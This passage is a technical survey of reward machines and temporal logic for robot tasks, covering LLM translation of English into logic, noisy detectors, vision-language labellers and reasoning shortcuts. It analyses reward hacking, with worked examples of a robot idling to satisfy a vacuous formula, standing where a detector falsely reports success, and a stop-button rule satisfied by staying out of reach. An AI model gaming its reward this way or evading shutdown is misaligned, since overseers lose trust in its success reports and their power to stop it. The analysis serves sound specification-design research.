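Reward machines can also come from formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes how true-or-false statements change over a sequence of steps. Three of its operators are enough for the mug:

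- G a means that a is true at every step.
- F a means that a is true now or at some later step.
- a U b means that b eventually becomes true, and a is true at every step until then.

The owner's task is then

G ¬broken ∧ (¬stored U washed) ∧ F (washed ∧ F stored)

A formula can require that a mug never breaks, that nobody stores it before it has been washed, and that a wash is eventually followed by storage. Software can convert such a formula into an automaton that tracks the task step by step.

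A formula can also be true because the situation it describes never arises. Suppose the designer writes only `G (washed → F stored)`, meaning that whenever the robot washes the mug, it later puts the mug away. If the robot does nothing for six steps, `washed` is false at every step, so the rule never applies and the formula holds. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. If the robot receives a reward of 1 after six steps whenever the formula holds, idling has a return of 0.590, the same as doing the job. Adding even a small penalty for movement makes idling the best policy.

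Here the designer can add F washed, which requires the robot to wash the mug. A similar addition does not work for rules about events that may never need to happen. For example, the rule "Whenever someone presses the stop button, the robot eventually stops" should not require anyone to press the button. A robot that nobody has tried to stop satisfies this rule, and so would one that learned to stay out of reach. Only a test in which someone presses the button shows whether the robot obeys.

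The English word "until" causes a related problem. "Don't put the mug away until you've washed it" does not require the robot to wash the mug, but the formula ¬stored U washed does. A translator has to decide which meaning the speaker intended.

### How accurately do language models translate English into logic?

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 requirements from real software documents. Each model translated every requirement into linear temporal logic five times, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. They concluded that general-purpose models are becoming useful assistants for writing such formulas, even without special training.

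Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, ran a much larger test. They generated 1,475 formulas, turned each into English with fixed rules, and had three language models paraphrase the result, giving 5,900 descriptions. Models then translated the descriptions back into formulas, and a program checked whether each formula was logically equivalent to the original. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 got 69.0% right and GPT-5.5 got 66.8%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex.

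Many of these formulas are stranger than anything a robot's owner would ask for, since a program assembled them at random and some have as many as 80 parts. Some of the English paraphrases were also wrong. People checked the paraphrases where every model had failed and rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by about 10 percentage points.

The five models that Bayat and colleagues tested also made errors on simpler formulas. They scored between 62% and 76% on VLTL, an older benchmark with only about 40 distinct formulas, on which other researchers had reported accuracies of 95% to 100%.

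Both tests probably miss some errors that would matter in a robot. Bayat and colleagues used placeholders such as "prop1" instead of real events, so the models did not have to work out which of a robot's symbols matched a phrase. *GinSign* (2025) measured the effect of this step on an earlier translator, Lang2LTL. Lang2LTL's formulas almost always had the right logical structure, but the share that also used the right symbols was 73.6% for traffic lights, 59.0% for search and rescue, and 38.8% for a warehouse.

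As with PDDL, automatic checks catch malformed formulas more easily than formulas with the wrong meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 86.2% of the translator's formulas were syntactically correct, satisfiable and nontrivial, but only 27.8% had the right meaning, so at least two thirds of the formulas that passed these checks were wrong. In *LTLGuard* (2026), grammar rules and retrieved examples helped Mistral-7B, a small open model, write valid formulas 92.8% of the time, but only 38.5% had the correct meaning. Both systems are weaker than current frontier models, for which the gap may be a different size.

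Bayat and colleagues' system uses fixed rules to translate the finished formula back into English, then asks the user to confirm the translation before the robot acts. This helps only if users notice when the translation differs from what they meant. The formula G (washed → F stored) comes back as something like "always, if the mug is washed, then eventually it is stored", which sounds like the right task.

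### Machines learned from noisy observations

Sometimes nobody writes the machine, and the agent has to work out the task from experience. Parac and colleagues designed a method called Prob-IRM for doing this with unreliable sensors. The agent knows which symbols exist, and it learns at the end of each episode whether it succeeded, failed or ran out of time. The method assumes that this verdict is always right, for example because a person gives it. Prob-IRM then does the following:

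1. It converts each sensor reading into a probability. In one example, a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time and 2 of the 108 squares on the office floor have coffee. When the sensor fires, the probability that there really is coffee is only 65%, because the other 106 squares produce so many false alarms.
2. It draws ten definite sequences of events from each uncertain one. A coffee reading with a probability of 65% appears in about six or seven of them.
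3. A program called ILASP searches for the machine with the lowest total score. Every rule in the machine adds to the score, and so does every sequence the machine fails to explain. Common sequences count for more, so ILASP can dismiss a rare one as a sensor error.
4. The agent trains with this machine, keeping a probability for each state the machine might be in. If the machine predicts the endings of episodes too poorly, ILASP learns a new one and the agent starts training again.

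Parac and colleagues tested the method at sensor confidence levels of 100%, 90% and 80%, where confidence is the probability that a detected event is real. Usually, only the sensor for the task's first event was noisy. For the coffee sensor in the example, 80% confidence requires the sensor to be right about 99.5% of the time, so the noise was milder than 80% might sound.

Prob-IRM did about as well as a correct handwritten reward machine on most tasks, though it took longer to train. An earlier method that treats sensor readings as correct worked on most tasks with perfect sensors but did much worse with noisy ones. At 80% sensor confidence, Prob-IRM did well when the agent had to visit a series of up to three places, worse with four and very badly with five. Longer tasks leave fewer error-free examples to learn from and take more computation. For the four-place task, ILASP used an average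 of 0.18% of the running time with perfect sensors and 27% at 80% confidence.

In one experiment, the learned machine did better than the correct one. Noise in the coffee, office and decoration sensors caused errors to build up in the correct machine's estimate of whether the task was complete, which ended some episodes early. The learned machine's different structure slowed this buildup. A machine that describes the task exactly can therefore be a poor choice for a robot with noisy sensors.

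Noise can also distort the agent's understanding of the task. In the coffee task, a randomly moving agent steps on decorations far more often than it delivers coffee. Without a correction for this imbalance, ILASP's first machines contained only the rule against stepping on decorations and nothing about coffee. Giving successes and failures equal total weight solved the problem. Favoring simple machines too strongly also produced machines that left out parts of a task.

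The same preference can make the learned task switch back and forth. Parac and colleagues describe a task in which going to either A or B counts as success. Under certain settings, a machine that accepts either place gets a worse score than one that fits only some of the evidence. ILASP therefore learns "go to A", switches to "go to B" once enough episodes have ended at B, and later switches back. Each switch takes more evidence than the last, so Parac and colleagues do not expect this to happen often in practice.

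More sensor data would not correct a learned machine if the training environment never separates two events. Suppose the only way into the office is through the room with the coffee machine. Every visit to the office then includes coffee, so "go to the office" explains the data as well as "bring coffee to the office" and is simpler. As Parac and colleagues note, Prob-IRM would learn this shorter task, and so would earlier methods that look for the smallest machine. If someone later opens a second door to the office, the agent can enter without coffee, and its reward machine will record a success.

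## Detectors that misjudge when a symbol is true

The correct reward machine for the mug gives a reward only when the robot has washed the mug and stored it unbroken. But the machine's only input is the labels from a labelling function. If that function outputs `stored` while the mug is still on the counter, the robot gets the full reward for an unfinished job.

Small error rates add up, because the detector runs on every step and one false report can end the task. Suppose a detector wrongly reports "done" on 1% of steps, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false report in 200 steps is

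1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is still 18%. Waiting for three reports in a row would cut the chance to about 0.02%, but only if the errors are independent. A detector that mistakes a reflection for a mug will probably make the same mistake on the next step, when the camera has almost the same view, so three reports may be little more reliable than one.

### Why training can seek out the errors

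A robot that moves at random only occasionally reaches a position where the camera angle misleads the detector. If the detector's output determines the reward, training can teach the robot to go to that position every time.

Doing the mug job properly takes six steps and has a return of 0.590. Suppose that there is a spot one step from the sink where the mug's reflection in the oven door can trigger the label `stored`, and that the detector is right everywhere else. The robot washes the mug on step 3, moves to this spot on step 4 and waits. If the false label appears with probability q on each step, the expected return is

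0.9³ × q / (1 − 0.9(1 − q))

For q = 0.5 this is 0.663, so the best policy is to wash the mug and stand by the oven. The same policy is best for any q above about 0.30. In a larger kitchen, where doing the job properly took 12 steps, that threshold would drop to about 0.07.

An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this. If 2% of the test images came from the spot by the oven and the detector got only half of those wrong, it would score 99%. After training, the robot would go to that spot in every episode, and its log would show a 100% success rate even though there were no mugs in the cupboard.

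Like errors in a planner's cost estimates, detector errors are dangerous when they are uneven, in this case when they cluster in places the robot can reach.

### Three ways to track progress

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that have a correct reward machine but an unreliable detector. The 2024 paper by Li and colleagues extends this work and compares three ways for an agent to estimate the machine's current state. In each, M is a model that takes as input the history hₜ of observations and actions up to step t.

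- **Naive** tracking treats the detector's labels as facts. M(hₜ) is a set of symbols, and the estimated state is ûₜ = δᵤ(ûₜ₋₁, M(hₜ)). An error on one step can affect every later estimate.
- **Independent Belief Updating (IBU)** keeps a probability for each machine state. M(hₜ) gives a probability to each possible set of symbols σ, and the update is

  ũₜ(u) = Σ 𝟙[δᵤ(u′, σ) = u] · ũₜ₋₁(u′) · M(hₜ)(σ)

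The sum runs over all previous states u′ and all sets σ. Multiplying the probabilities treats the detector's errors on different steps as independent. Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM) instead predicts the machine state directly from the whole history, so ũₜ = M(hₜ). M can be a recurrent neural network, which can learn that two looks at the same object are not independent evidence.

In both papers, the agents received the true reward during training but could not see the true labels. A false label could therefore mislead an agent about its progress but could not earn it any reward, so this problem is milder than the one in the oven example.

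Under these conditions, Li and colleagues prove that the choice of detector does not change which behaviour is best. The detector's output depends only on the history, which the agent already has, so an ideal learner could ignore a bad detector. But real learners rely on the detector's estimates because the raw history is hard to learn from.

### Digging for gold

In the main example, a robot on a grid must dig up gold and take it to a depot. Four cells contain gold and two contain iron pyrite, which is worthless. The robot cannot reliably tell them apart, but it has an estimate of how likely each cell is to contain gold.

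The estimated probability of gold in one of the pyrite cells is 0.6. Naive tracking rounds this up to 1, so the trained robot typically digs there and goes straight to the depot with no gold.

IBU goes wrong in a different way. Suppose the robot digs in a cell with an estimate of 0.3. Its belief that it has gold rises to 0.3. If it digs there again, the belief rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and after k digs it is

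1 − 0.7ᵏ

The estimated probability that the robot has gold is 0.83 after five digs in the same cell and 0.97 after ten. The correct probability stays at 0.3, because either every dig in that cell produces gold or none does. The trained robot dug repeatedly in the same places before it went to the depot.

For TDM, Li and colleagues used a version of IBU that updates only on the first dig in each cell. The robot then dug in several different cells, which does improve its chances.

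The 2022 paper varied the size of the errors in a similar grid. Naive tracking, called Thresholding in that paper, worked well with small errors but failed once an error pushed a cell's estimate to the wrong side of 50%. IBU did poorly overall. Counting each cell only once made the robot much more robust, but this correction requires knowing which readings share a cause, which is easy on a small grid but much harder with camera images.

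### The traffic light and the kitchen

Two other environments hide part of the scene from the agent. In Traffic Light, the agent must drive through an intersection to collect a package and then return home. If it runs a red light, it isn't penalized until it gets home. Its camera faces forward, so it cannot see the light when it reverses through the intersection.

In Kitchen, a cleaning robot starts in the foyer of a house. Before it leaves, the dishes must be clean, the stove wiped and the trash emptied. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the robot has to go into the kitchen to check.

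The 2024 paper's appendix describes how the trained agents behaved:

| Method | Gold mining | Traffic Light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Digs in a nearby pyrite cell, then goes to the depot | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Goes in and finishes the chores |
| IBU | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Waits for green | Wanders around outside the kitchen |
| TDM | Digs in several cells | Waits for green | Goes in and finishes the chores |

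The light is usually not red, so when the agent cannot see it, naive tracking always records no violation. Reversing is also faster than waiting. IBU tracks the probability that the light was red, and its agent learned to face forward and wait.

In the kitchen example, IBU treats every step outside the kitchen as a new one-in-three chance that a chore is done, so its estimate for each chore after t steps is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps, this is 0.98, and the estimate that all three chores are done is about 0.95. The correct probability that all three are done is still (1/3)³, or about 0.04.

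Naive tracking is also wrong in the kitchen example, because it records every chore as unfinished. This error is harmless because it sends the robot into the kitchen, where it can see what needs doing. The same rounding to the likelier answer was dangerous at the traffic light, so a detector's error rate alone does not show how much damage it will do.

In a third environment, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour and then enter a portal. All three methods learned the task, although only TDM estimated the machine state accurately when the car moved at random. The detectors were least certain when the car was near the distance that counts as touching. Li and colleagues think the trained cars avoided this uncertainty by driving closer, which would mean that training with true rewards taught them to do so.

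### What a perfect detector could fix

Better detectors would not solve all of these problems. Li and colleagues call a tracking method consistent if, with the best possible model M, it would give the right probability to every machine state after every history.

| Method | What M predicts | Consistent if the agent sees the full state | Consistent if part of the state is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
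| Naive | One set of symbols | Yes | No |
| IBU | Probabilities for sets of symbols | Yes | No |
| TDM | Probabilities for machine states | Yes | Yes |

Naive tracking fails with hidden information because it cannot represent a 50% chance. The proof that IBU can also fail uses an example like this one. A mug is equally likely to be inside or outside a shut cupboard, and the reward machine moves to state u₁ if the mug is ever inside. IBU gives u₁ a probability of 0.5. The robot then opens the door and finds that the mug was never there, so the probability should drop to zero. But IBU cannot lower its estimate, because the machine has no transition out of u₁.

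TDM avoids this, and in the experiments it matched an agent with true labels fairly closely in both learning speed and final performance. Agents with a memory but no reward machine made little progress. However, TDM needs a model trained for the particular reward machine. Li and colleagues collected 2,000 episodes in each of the three larger environments and labelled them with the true machine states. Changing the task would require new labels, and some events may be too rare to learn from.

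A general-purpose model can supply labels for Naive or IBU without this training. In Traffic Light, GPT-4o did nearly as well as a detector trained on true labels, though that comparison used recordings of random driving. Even with a better detector, IBU would still treat related errors as independent.

### Labels that become unreliable after training

A detector can also get worse once the robot is in use, for example if its lens gets dirty. Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with correct reward machines and perfect labels until they succeeded every time. They then corrupted some of the labels at random, removing a symbol or replacing it with another. The table shows how often the agents still succeeded.

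| Share of labels corrupted | CookieWorld | SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button that makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, then has to find and eat it. In the failed episodes, the agent ran out of time. In SymbolWorld, a playing-card symbol at the start shows the agent what to collect, and an arrow may show which room to collect it from. SymbolWorld looks much safer in the table, but in every failure there, the agent collected the wrong symbol.

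A single badly timed labelling error is enough to make the agent pursue the wrong goal. If the agent should collect a club but the first label shows a spade, the reward machine moves to the state for collecting a spade. Perfect labels from then on do not correct the mistake. The agent efficiently collects the spade, and its reward machine records a success.

### Reward machines with a vision-language model as the detector

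*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) tests a current model as the labelling function in a system where the labels also determine the reward. A language model reads a task description, lists the symbols it needs and writes a reward machine. A vision-language model then decides which symbols are true in each image. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, does both jobs.

Writing the machines was the easier part. In 120 attempts across 12 tasks, the model wrote 114 machines that were equivalent to an expert's. The other six were malformed, for example because two transitions could apply at once. A program can detect that kind of fault before training. When the model received the expert's list of symbols, all 120 were equivalent. These results depended on asking the model for a separate machine for each independent part of a task. When it had to write one machine for the whole task, it failed every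 time on three of the four robot-arm tasks.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained the policies with the expert-written machines and symbols, so their success rates measure the effect of the detector, not of the whole process from description to behaviour.

Their method of tracking the task extends IBU with two kinds of information: how often the detector is wrong about each symbol, and which combinations of symbols are physically possible. One example is an 8×8 grid with six objects, each of which has a colour and a shape. The agent needs to reach something red. The detector reports "red" but no shape, which cannot be right. Suppose it detects 90% of the symbols that are true and wrongly reports 5% of those that are false. There are two main explanations:

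- The agent is on one of the 58 empty cells, and "red" is a false report: 58/64 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.037.
- The agent is on one of the two red objects, and the detector missed its shape: 2/64 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.0024.

The probability that the agent has not reached a red object is therefore about 94%, whereas naive tracking would have recorded a success. The reward at each step is the change in the estimated total reward from the machine so far, so the agent can lose reward it gained earlier if later images make success look less likely.

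The detector's accuracy varied widely. It labelled 99.6% of symbols correctly on the grid and was almost as reliable in a 3D room where the agent picks up boxes and balls. In a simulation of a robot arm with a drawer, a window and two locks, it was right about the locks and the position of a cube at least 97% of the time. But it was right about whether the drawer was open only 74.6% of the time, and about whether the window was open only 59.0% of the time. The window was fully open in 36.1% of the images, so always labelling it "not open" would have been right 63.9% of the time.

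The next table shows success rates for the robot arm. The last column gives results for the full method with true labels in place of the model's. This isolates the detector's effect and can also serve as an audit.

| Task | Naive | IBU | Full method | Full method with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock the drawer and window | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
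| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Only the close-and-lock task requires the detector to recognize a closed drawer and window. In the opening tasks, knowing about the locks can help, because a locked drawer cannot be open. The full method also used machines with extra states for the locks, so its advantage over Naive and IBU does not come from the probability calculation alone.

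Bad labels do not fully explain the score of 0.53. With the same labels but another learning algorithm, the robot closed and locked everything in 92% of trials. That algorithm did worse on the cube tasks, scoring 0.61 and 0.47. The researchers also saved each policy at several points in training and kept the version with the highest true success rate. An owner who had only the detector's labels could not use true success rates to choose the algorithm or the version.

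### When 2% of labels are wrong

The detector made too few mistakes on the grid to show how errors affect the methods, so Parac, Ardon and colleagues flipped some of the true labels at random. In the ordering task, the agent must visit all six objects in an order set by colour. In the avoidance task, it must visit a red, a blue and a green object without touching a triangle.

| Task | Labels flipped | Episodes in which Naive lost track | Success: Naive | Success: IBU | Success: full method |
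|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Ordering | 2% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Ordering | 5% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Avoidance | 0.5% | 11% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Avoidance | 2% | 37% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Avoidance | 5% | 64% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

With 2% of labels wrong, even the best method failed about one time in five on the ordering task. These errors were independent, the kind that belief tracking handles best. The full method also needs a reasonable estimate of the error rate. On the ordering task with 5% of labels flipped, assuming half the true rate made little difference, but assuming twice the true rate reduced success to zero.

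None of these experiments fully tests whether a robot will learn to exploit a bad detector. Most of the policies learned from fixed recordings, which limits a robot's chances to discover new errors. Parac, Ardon and colleagues let agents explore during training only in the grid experiments, using a smaller detector trained on the model's labels. That detector was almost perfectly accurate, and the agents did as well as agents whose detector was trained on true labels. A much harder test would let a robot arm explore freely while the unreliable window detector controlled its reward.

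### Vision-language models as detectors for planners

Symbolic planners face a similar problem when they get their facts from images. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) had vision-language models answer yes-or-no questions such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?" The answers supplied the starting state, and the model checked the preconditions before each action and the effects afterwards. If an answer did not match the plan, the system rebuilt the state and replanned.

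With five open models, this approach solved 46% of tasks that involved stacking blocks, compared with 9% when the same models chose actions directly. In a simulated household, it solved only 5% of tasks, compared with 34% for the models acting directly. One household episode could require up to 120 answers. Even if each answer were independently correct 99% of the time, all 120 would be correct in only 30% of episodes.

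The household answers were much less accurate. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.2 was right 98% of the time about whether the robot was holding something and 94% of the time about whether one object was on top of another. It scored 73% on whether objects were next to each other, 63% on whether something was within reach and 53% on whether something was open. Some of these questions are hard to answer from one viewpoint, and newer models may do better.

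Many of the resulting failures were easy to see. When a model wrongly judged a precondition false, the planner could reach a dead end. When it wrongly judged one true, the robot kept attempting an action that the simulator rejected. *SkillWrapper* also notes that one wrong truth value can make planning fail.

A detector can also return "unknown", and designers have to decide how the planner should treat that result. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) lets a vision-language model answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and treats "unknown" as "false". This is cautious for a predicate such as `NoObjectsOnTopTable`, because the robot will not assume that a table it cannot see is clear. But for `broken`, the same rule would count a mug with a hidden crack as intact.

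### Mistaken reports that a task is finished

A detector that falsely reports success tends to do more harm than one that misses it. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) examines systems in which a vision-language model gives commands to a learned controller and a detector decides when each command is complete. The researchers corrupted 10%, 30% or 50% of the detector's verdicts. Performance did not suffer at 10%, but at higher rates false positives reduced it drastically, probably because the system moved on to the next command too early. False negatives had only a moderate effect.

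The researchers warn that this last result may depend on the errors being independent. If a detector has an independent 50% chance of missing a completed command on each check, it will miss the command five times in a row only about 3% of the time. But if an open cupboard door blocks the camera, the detector may keep missing the command for as long as the door stays open.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models could judge from recordings whether a robot had succeeded. The benchmark contains 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, and three quarters of the failures happened naturally. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.50. Gemini 3 Flash did best with 0.77, and Gemma-4-31B, the detector in RM-VLM, scored 0.75. The five models built specifically to detect robot failures scored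 only 0.50 to 0.63.

Models did well when they could judge success from how an object had moved. They did badly when success depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted in a hole, and none scored above 0.60 on such assembly tasks. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to report success. More reasoning did not correct this bias, but cropping the images to the relevant area raised the best model's score by about two percentage points.

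A detector with a score of 0.77 could be a poor source of reward for a robot that is just starting to learn. Suppose it correctly classifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and the robot succeeds in 10 of its first 100 attempts. On average, the detector will label 7.7 of the successes and 20.7 of the failures as successes, so 73% of the rewards will go to failed attempts. If the robot already succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts, only 3% of the rewards will go to failed attempts.

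## Learned symbols that acquire the wrong meaning

The detectors in the previous section had fixed intended meanings, even if they could make mistakes, such as reporting a mug on the counter as `stored`. Some systems instead learn their symbols from whether the final answer, reward or plan was right, without being shown what each symbol refers to. Such a system can learn the wrong meaning for a symbol and still make no errors in training, because it applies that meaning consistently.

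Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, say a system has taken a reasoning shortcut when its answers are accurate and obey its rules but its symbols have the wrong meanings. Most research on shortcuts concerns classifiers in which a neural network turns an image into symbols and fixed rules turn the symbols into an answer. The training images come with correct answers but usually without labels for the symbols.

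### A car that confuses pedestrians with red lights

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known example. A car must stop if its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network has learned the two symbols the wrong way round, so that `red_light` is true when there is a pedestrian and `pedestrian` is true when there is a red light. The car still stops whenever it should. Someone then reuses the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. In an emergency, the ambulance would stop at a red light with nobody crossing, but drive on when a pedestrian is in front of it and the light is green.

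| In the scene | Symbols reported | Car should | Car does | Ambulance should | Ambulance does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | Go | Go | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian only | `red_light` | Stop | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Red light only | `pedestrian` | Stop | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The car makes the right decision in every row, so more training images would not expose the swap. The ambulance drives at the pedestrian and waits at an empty crossing. A formal check that the car stops whenever `pedestrian` is true would pass, but it would actually test whether the car stops at red lights.

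To define a shortcut formally, let g be the true facts in a scene, α(g) the symbols the network reports for them, and β(c) the answer the rules give for a set of symbols c. If the network always reports the same symbols for the same facts, α is a reasoning shortcut when

α ≠ id and β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

Here id is the intended mapping, which reports every fact correctly. The number of shortcuts is therefore

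Σ 𝟙[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1

The sum runs over every mapping the network could learn, and subtracting 1 removes the intended one.

For the car, a scene with neither a pedestrian nor a red light must produce no symbols, because that is the only combination that means "go". Each of the other three scenes can produce any of the three combinations that mean "stop". That gives 3³ = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. In an emergency, 15 of the 26 would send the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one kind of scene.

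### Symmetric rules and gaps in the data

The car's rule treats its two symbols identically, so correct answers cannot show which is which. If each combination of symbols led to a different answer, and the training data covered every combination, there would be no shortcuts.

Gaps in the data can also leave a symbol's meaning undetermined. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give a small addition task with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose a network reads a handwritten image of each number and must assign each image a different number. The training data show only that the images of 0 and 3 add up to 3, as do the images of 1 and 2.

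Eight readings fit the two sums. Written as the numbers assigned to the images of 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order, they are 0123, 0213, 3120, 3210, 1032, 1302, 2031 and 2301. Only the first is intended, so the other seven are shortcuts. A million more pictures of the same two sums would not rule out any of them. If the data also included an example where the image of 1 added to itself makes 2, only 0123 and 3120 would remain. Also including an example where the image of 0 added to itself makes 0 would leave only 0123.

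### Finding shortcuts with a constraint solver

Takemura and colleagues search for shortcuts before any training takes place. A person supplies the rules and the intended meaning of each symbol, and the method then works as follows:

1. It checks that the intended meanings satisfy the rules.
2. It excludes the intended mapping and asks a constraint solver for any other mapping that satisfies the rules. If there is none, the task has no shortcuts.
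3. If there is one, it picks a symbol that this shortcut gets wrong and adds a constraint that fixes the symbol's correct meaning.
4. It repeats the search until no shortcuts remain.

In the addition task, fixing the reading of 1 leaves two mappings, and fixing the reading of 0 leaves only one. Takemura and colleagues prove that a complete search finds every one-to-one shortcut. Each repair removes at least one shortcut and never excludes the intended mapping.

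Checking only for swapped pairs can miss symbols that have learned the wrong meanings. Suppose three symbols should stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require only that each be one more than the last, counting 0 as the number after 2. Swapping any two meanings breaks a rule, but shifting all three to 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1 breaks none.

Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every large task. Takemura and colleagues tested their method on eight benchmark tasks and stopped any search that reached 10,000 shortcuts. Every search took less than 0.6 seconds. The repair column gives the number of constraints added when different outputs could share a meaning.

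| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts, shared meanings allowed | Shortcuts, one-to-one only | Constraints added by repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR (digits) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half (digits) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (digits) | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math (digits) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (visual logic) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | Failed |
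| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | Failed |

In Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, repair had to fix the meaning of every output, which is little different from labelling them all by hand. In CLE4EVR and SDD-OIA, repair had not finished after 100 steps. This is puzzling because each step should fix a new output, so repair should take at most 8 steps for CLE4EVR and 21 for SDD-OIA. The programs may represent these tasks differently from the paper's definitions. Choosing the symbols at random did repair CLE4EVR in 80% of runs.

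The count for each of the last four tasks is based on two to eight artificial training examples. A full dataset might rule out many of those shortcuts. The method analyses the rules rather than a trained network, so it cannot show which of the possible meanings a particular network has learned.

### Remedies

The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues compares experiments with different remedies. "All removed" means the remedy prevented every shortcut in that group of tasks.

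| Remedy | Digit arithmetic | Kandinsky | BDD-OIA driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for the symbols | All removed | All removed | Some remained |
| A few labelled examples of each symbol | All removed | All removed | Some remained |
| Training on several tasks | All removed | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reconstructing the image | All removed | Not tested | Not tested |
| Processing objects separately | Not tested | Some remained | Not tested |

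Labels are the most direct remedy, but in the worst case people would have to label every combination of symbols, because a flexible network could fit the labelled combinations and get the rest wrong. Foundation models can supply labels with less human effort, though they sometimes misidentify even basic visual concepts.

Extra tasks help if they break the symmetry. In the addition task, also training the network to identify the smaller number in each pair cuts the eight readings to two. Training it on products instead leaves four, and using both extra tasks leaves only the intended one. Marconato and colleagues discuss a similar task with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, where reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 changes neither the sum nor the product. Learning the products as well therefore doesn't rule out every shortcut, although they write that it does.

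Training the car on the ambulance's rule as well would leave three of the 26 shortcuts. These get the red light wrong only when there is also a pedestrian, so they do no harm under either rule, though they could under a third rule.

Reconstruction makes the system redraw the image from its symbols, which it cannot do well if two digits share a symbol. If the addition task allowed different digits to share a number, there would be 16 possible readings. Reconstruction would remove the eight that merge digits but leave the eight listed above. Reconstruction is also impractical for street scenes, because a few symbols cannot describe the whole image.

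Processing each object separately limits what the network can confuse. Suppose the answer shows only whether two binary digits differ. A network that reads both digits together has 15 possible shortcuts. One that reads each digit separately with the same detector has only one, which swaps 0 and 1. In street scenes, a person or an automatic detector must first find the objects, and automatic detectors add their own errors.

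Another method, called bears, leaves the shortcuts in place but shows which symbols they affect. It trains several networks that all give correct answers, and encourages them to learn different meanings for the symbols. If the networks disagree about `pedestrian` but agree about `green_light`, the training data do not determine what `pedestrian` means. Five to ten networks were enough in practice. When researchers used the disagreements to choose which symbols to label, they needed fewer labels than with standard methods.

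A single network usually gives no such warning, partly because many networks predict each symbol independently. For a scene with only a pedestrian, a network that could not tell the symbols apart should give a 50% probability to `pedestrian` alone and 50% to `red_light` alone. If it instead predicts each symbol independently at 50%, it gives a 25% probability to neither being true, in which case the rule outputs "go". Training penalizes that answer, which pushes the network towards confidence in one meaning, whether or not it is the right one.

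### Reward machines that learn their own labels

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers. The BDD-OIA benchmark uses dashcam images, and no vehicle acts on the classifier's answers. The ambulance case is an illustration. A robot that acted on swapped symbols could clearly do harm, but we infer this from how classifiers behave.

The closest work on agents is *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili and colleagues, 2024). It replaces the labelling function with a neural network that estimates how likely each symbol is to be true. The agent knows the automaton for its task and learns what the symbols mean from its rewards. In one task, it must reach a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door, and avoid lava throughout. It can reach the pickaxe and gem in either order, so it can't learn from the rewards which symbol means which object.

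Umili and colleagues also developed an algorithm that finds every shortcut a task formula allows, over a thousand times faster than checking each mapping. According to the 2026 overview, formulas that researchers commonly use in reinforcement learning had extremely many shortcuts. The shortcuts did not impair learning on single tasks, because they renamed symbols without merging any.

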